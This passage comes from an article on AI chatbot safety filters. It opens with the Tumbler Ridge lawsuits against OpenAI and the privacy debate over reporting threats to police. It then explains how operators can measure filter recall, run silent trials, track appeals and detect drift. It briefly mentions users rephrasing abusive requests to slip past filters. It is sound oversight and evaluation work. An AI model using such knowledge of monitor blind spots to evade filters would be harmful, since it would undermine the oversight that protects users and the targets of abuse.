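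British Columbia and survivors of the shooting are suing OpenAI for negligence. On 3 December, a US judge ordered the release of most of the chat logs, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. The judge described ChatGPT's responses to the user as a central issue in the cases, and no referral rule would have corrected those responses.

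### The privacy objection

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, law professor Robert Diab argues against a legal duty to report. People use chatbots to write crime fiction and to vent, and an AI company sees only fragments of their lives. Diab points out that in Tumbler Ridge the police already knew about the user's mental health crises and had once seized guns from her home. A duty to report would encourage companies to send the police every ambiguous case, and people who feared a report might stop discussing violent or frightening thoughts.

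Internet law specialist Michael Geist sees little difference between asking OpenAI to monitor and report on chats and asking Google to do the same with emails, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says that reporting begins only when harm is imminent, and that safer product design could keep some cases from getting that far.

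Mistaken or disputed referrals can have serious consequences. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI about an alleged plan to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI supplied the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A referral should include both sides of the conversation, because the replies may change what the messages appear to mean.

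Canadian law already requires internet providers to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for these cases in the first half of 2026. But reviewers can often recognise illegal images from the images alone, while a referral for planned violence depends on predicting whether someone will act.

The objection is strongest against a broad legal duty with a low threshold. According to the Parliament of Canada, Bill C-34 would require chatbot operators to take "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations". The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that vague wording and large penalties could push companies to report false positives to be safe. The cost rule predicts this if a company pays for misses but not for false referrals.

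This argument is weaker against a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case, where employees had already read the conversations and considered them serious enough for a ban. But a looser rule would also have sent other people's chats to the police, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many. OpenAI could find out by applying the new criteria to its old cases. According to Diab, the company told the Canadian government in March that it would re-examine past cases. Publishing the number of additional referrals would let outsiders judge the drawbacks of the change as well as its benefits.

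Some people propose placing an independent body of threat assessors between companies and the police. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting but objects that companies would still have to scan private conversations. For companies that already scan them, such a body would at least keep some weak cases from reaching the police.

### Why flags cannot reveal recall

After launch, an operator collects labels on the replies its filter has flagged. These labels give the filter's precision but not its recall, which also depends on how many violations the filter missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 300 of 500 flags. Recall is 91 percent if the filter missed 30 violations and 9 percent if it missed 3,000, but the labels are the same in both cases.

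The operator therefore has to audit a random sample of the replies that the filter passed. In the earlier example, the filter passes 989,500 replies without review, and 90 of them are violations. An audit of 5,000 would probably find none, but the filter could still have missed up to about 594. Since it blocked or held 540 violations, the operator could conclude only that it detects at least 48 percent of them, although the true figure is 86 percent. An audit of 20,000 replies that found no violations would raise the lower limit to 78 percent. Weighted sampling reduces the work, as long as every passed reply has some chance of selection.

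The reviewers should not see the scores, which could influence their judgement. The sample should also include replies that skipped the filter because of an error or an unsupported file type.

Operators who have promised not to read their customers' conversations can't run this audit. Faulkner and colleagues tested a substitute that gives a checking model only a scrambled numerical representation of each text. Accuracy rose by at most 3 percentage points over the guards' own, and it fell slightly for one guard. These operators could instead ask some customers for permission to audit their conversations, though those who agree may differ from the rest.

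### Trial runs without enforcement

Before a new filter blocks anything, the operator can run it on live traffic and only record what it would have done. The new and old filters should receive the same replies, including those the old one blocks. The trial should last several weeks, because failure rates vary from week to week even when the model stays the same.

Reviewers can use flags to tell which filter has the higher recall, but not what either filter's recall is. If the old filter catches 300 violations and the new one catches 330 in the same traffic, the new filter's recall is 1.1 times the old one's, however many violations both missed. To tell which recall is higher, reviewers need to read only the replies on which the filters disagree, because the others affect both equally.

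If 250 of the violations appear in both sets, the operator can also roughly estimate the total as 300 × 330 / 250, or 396. Together the filters found 380, so they would have missed about 16. But this calculation assumes that the filters make independent mistakes. Real filters tend to miss the same violations, so the true number missed is probably higher.

A silent trial can't show how people react to being blocked. Some will rephrase an acceptable request, and others will look for wording that gets an abusive one through. The operator can measure this by switching the filter on for a small, random share of users first.

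### What appeals can measure

Suppose 1,000 users each have one reply blocked, 50 appeal, and reviewers reverse 20 of the blocks. That is 2 percent of all blocks, but it can understate the share that were mistaken because most users don't appeal. If reviewers also check a random 200 of the other 950 blocks and find 60 mistakes, then about 285 of the 950 were mistaken. Appeals would then have caught only 20 of roughly 305 mistaken blocks.

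OpenAI lets users appeal against bans, but its April account of the process gives no figures. For each language, an operator should track the number of appeals, the share it upholds and the time it takes to decide them. A fall in appeals could mean that the filter has improved or that users have given up. The target of an abusive message often isn't a user, so the operator also needs a way for non-users to report abuse.

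### When to set a new threshold

A new model or policy should always prompt a new measurement. Other changes, such as a supplier's filter update or a new group of customers, are harder to notice.

To detect changes in the filter's scores and find their causes, the operator can score a fixed set of, say, 1,000 replies every day. If those scores change, the supplier has probably altered the filter. If they stay the same while the scores of live replies rise, the change comes from the users or the model that answers them. Running older prompts through the current model can then show which. The operator should decide in advance what counts as an unusual change, such as a share of replies in the review band that falls outside the range of the previous eight weeks.

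One serious miss is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of how often the filter fails. The operator should first find out whether the reply scored just below the threshold, scored very low or never reached the filter. Lowering the threshold helps only in the first case. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated detection of violent activity. Setting a fixed date for such reviews is useful because gradual changes may never set off an alarm.

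Each decision needs a dated record that names the person responsible, the versions of the model, filter and policy, and the test data. It should also give the measured error rates with their confidence intervals, the weight assumed for each outcome, the expected number of reviews, and the alternatives rejected and why. A later manager can then change one assumption without repeating the tests. For example, if the manager thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false blocks instead of 50, the band for the fallible reviewers described above changes from 0.007–0.12 to 0.017–0.24.
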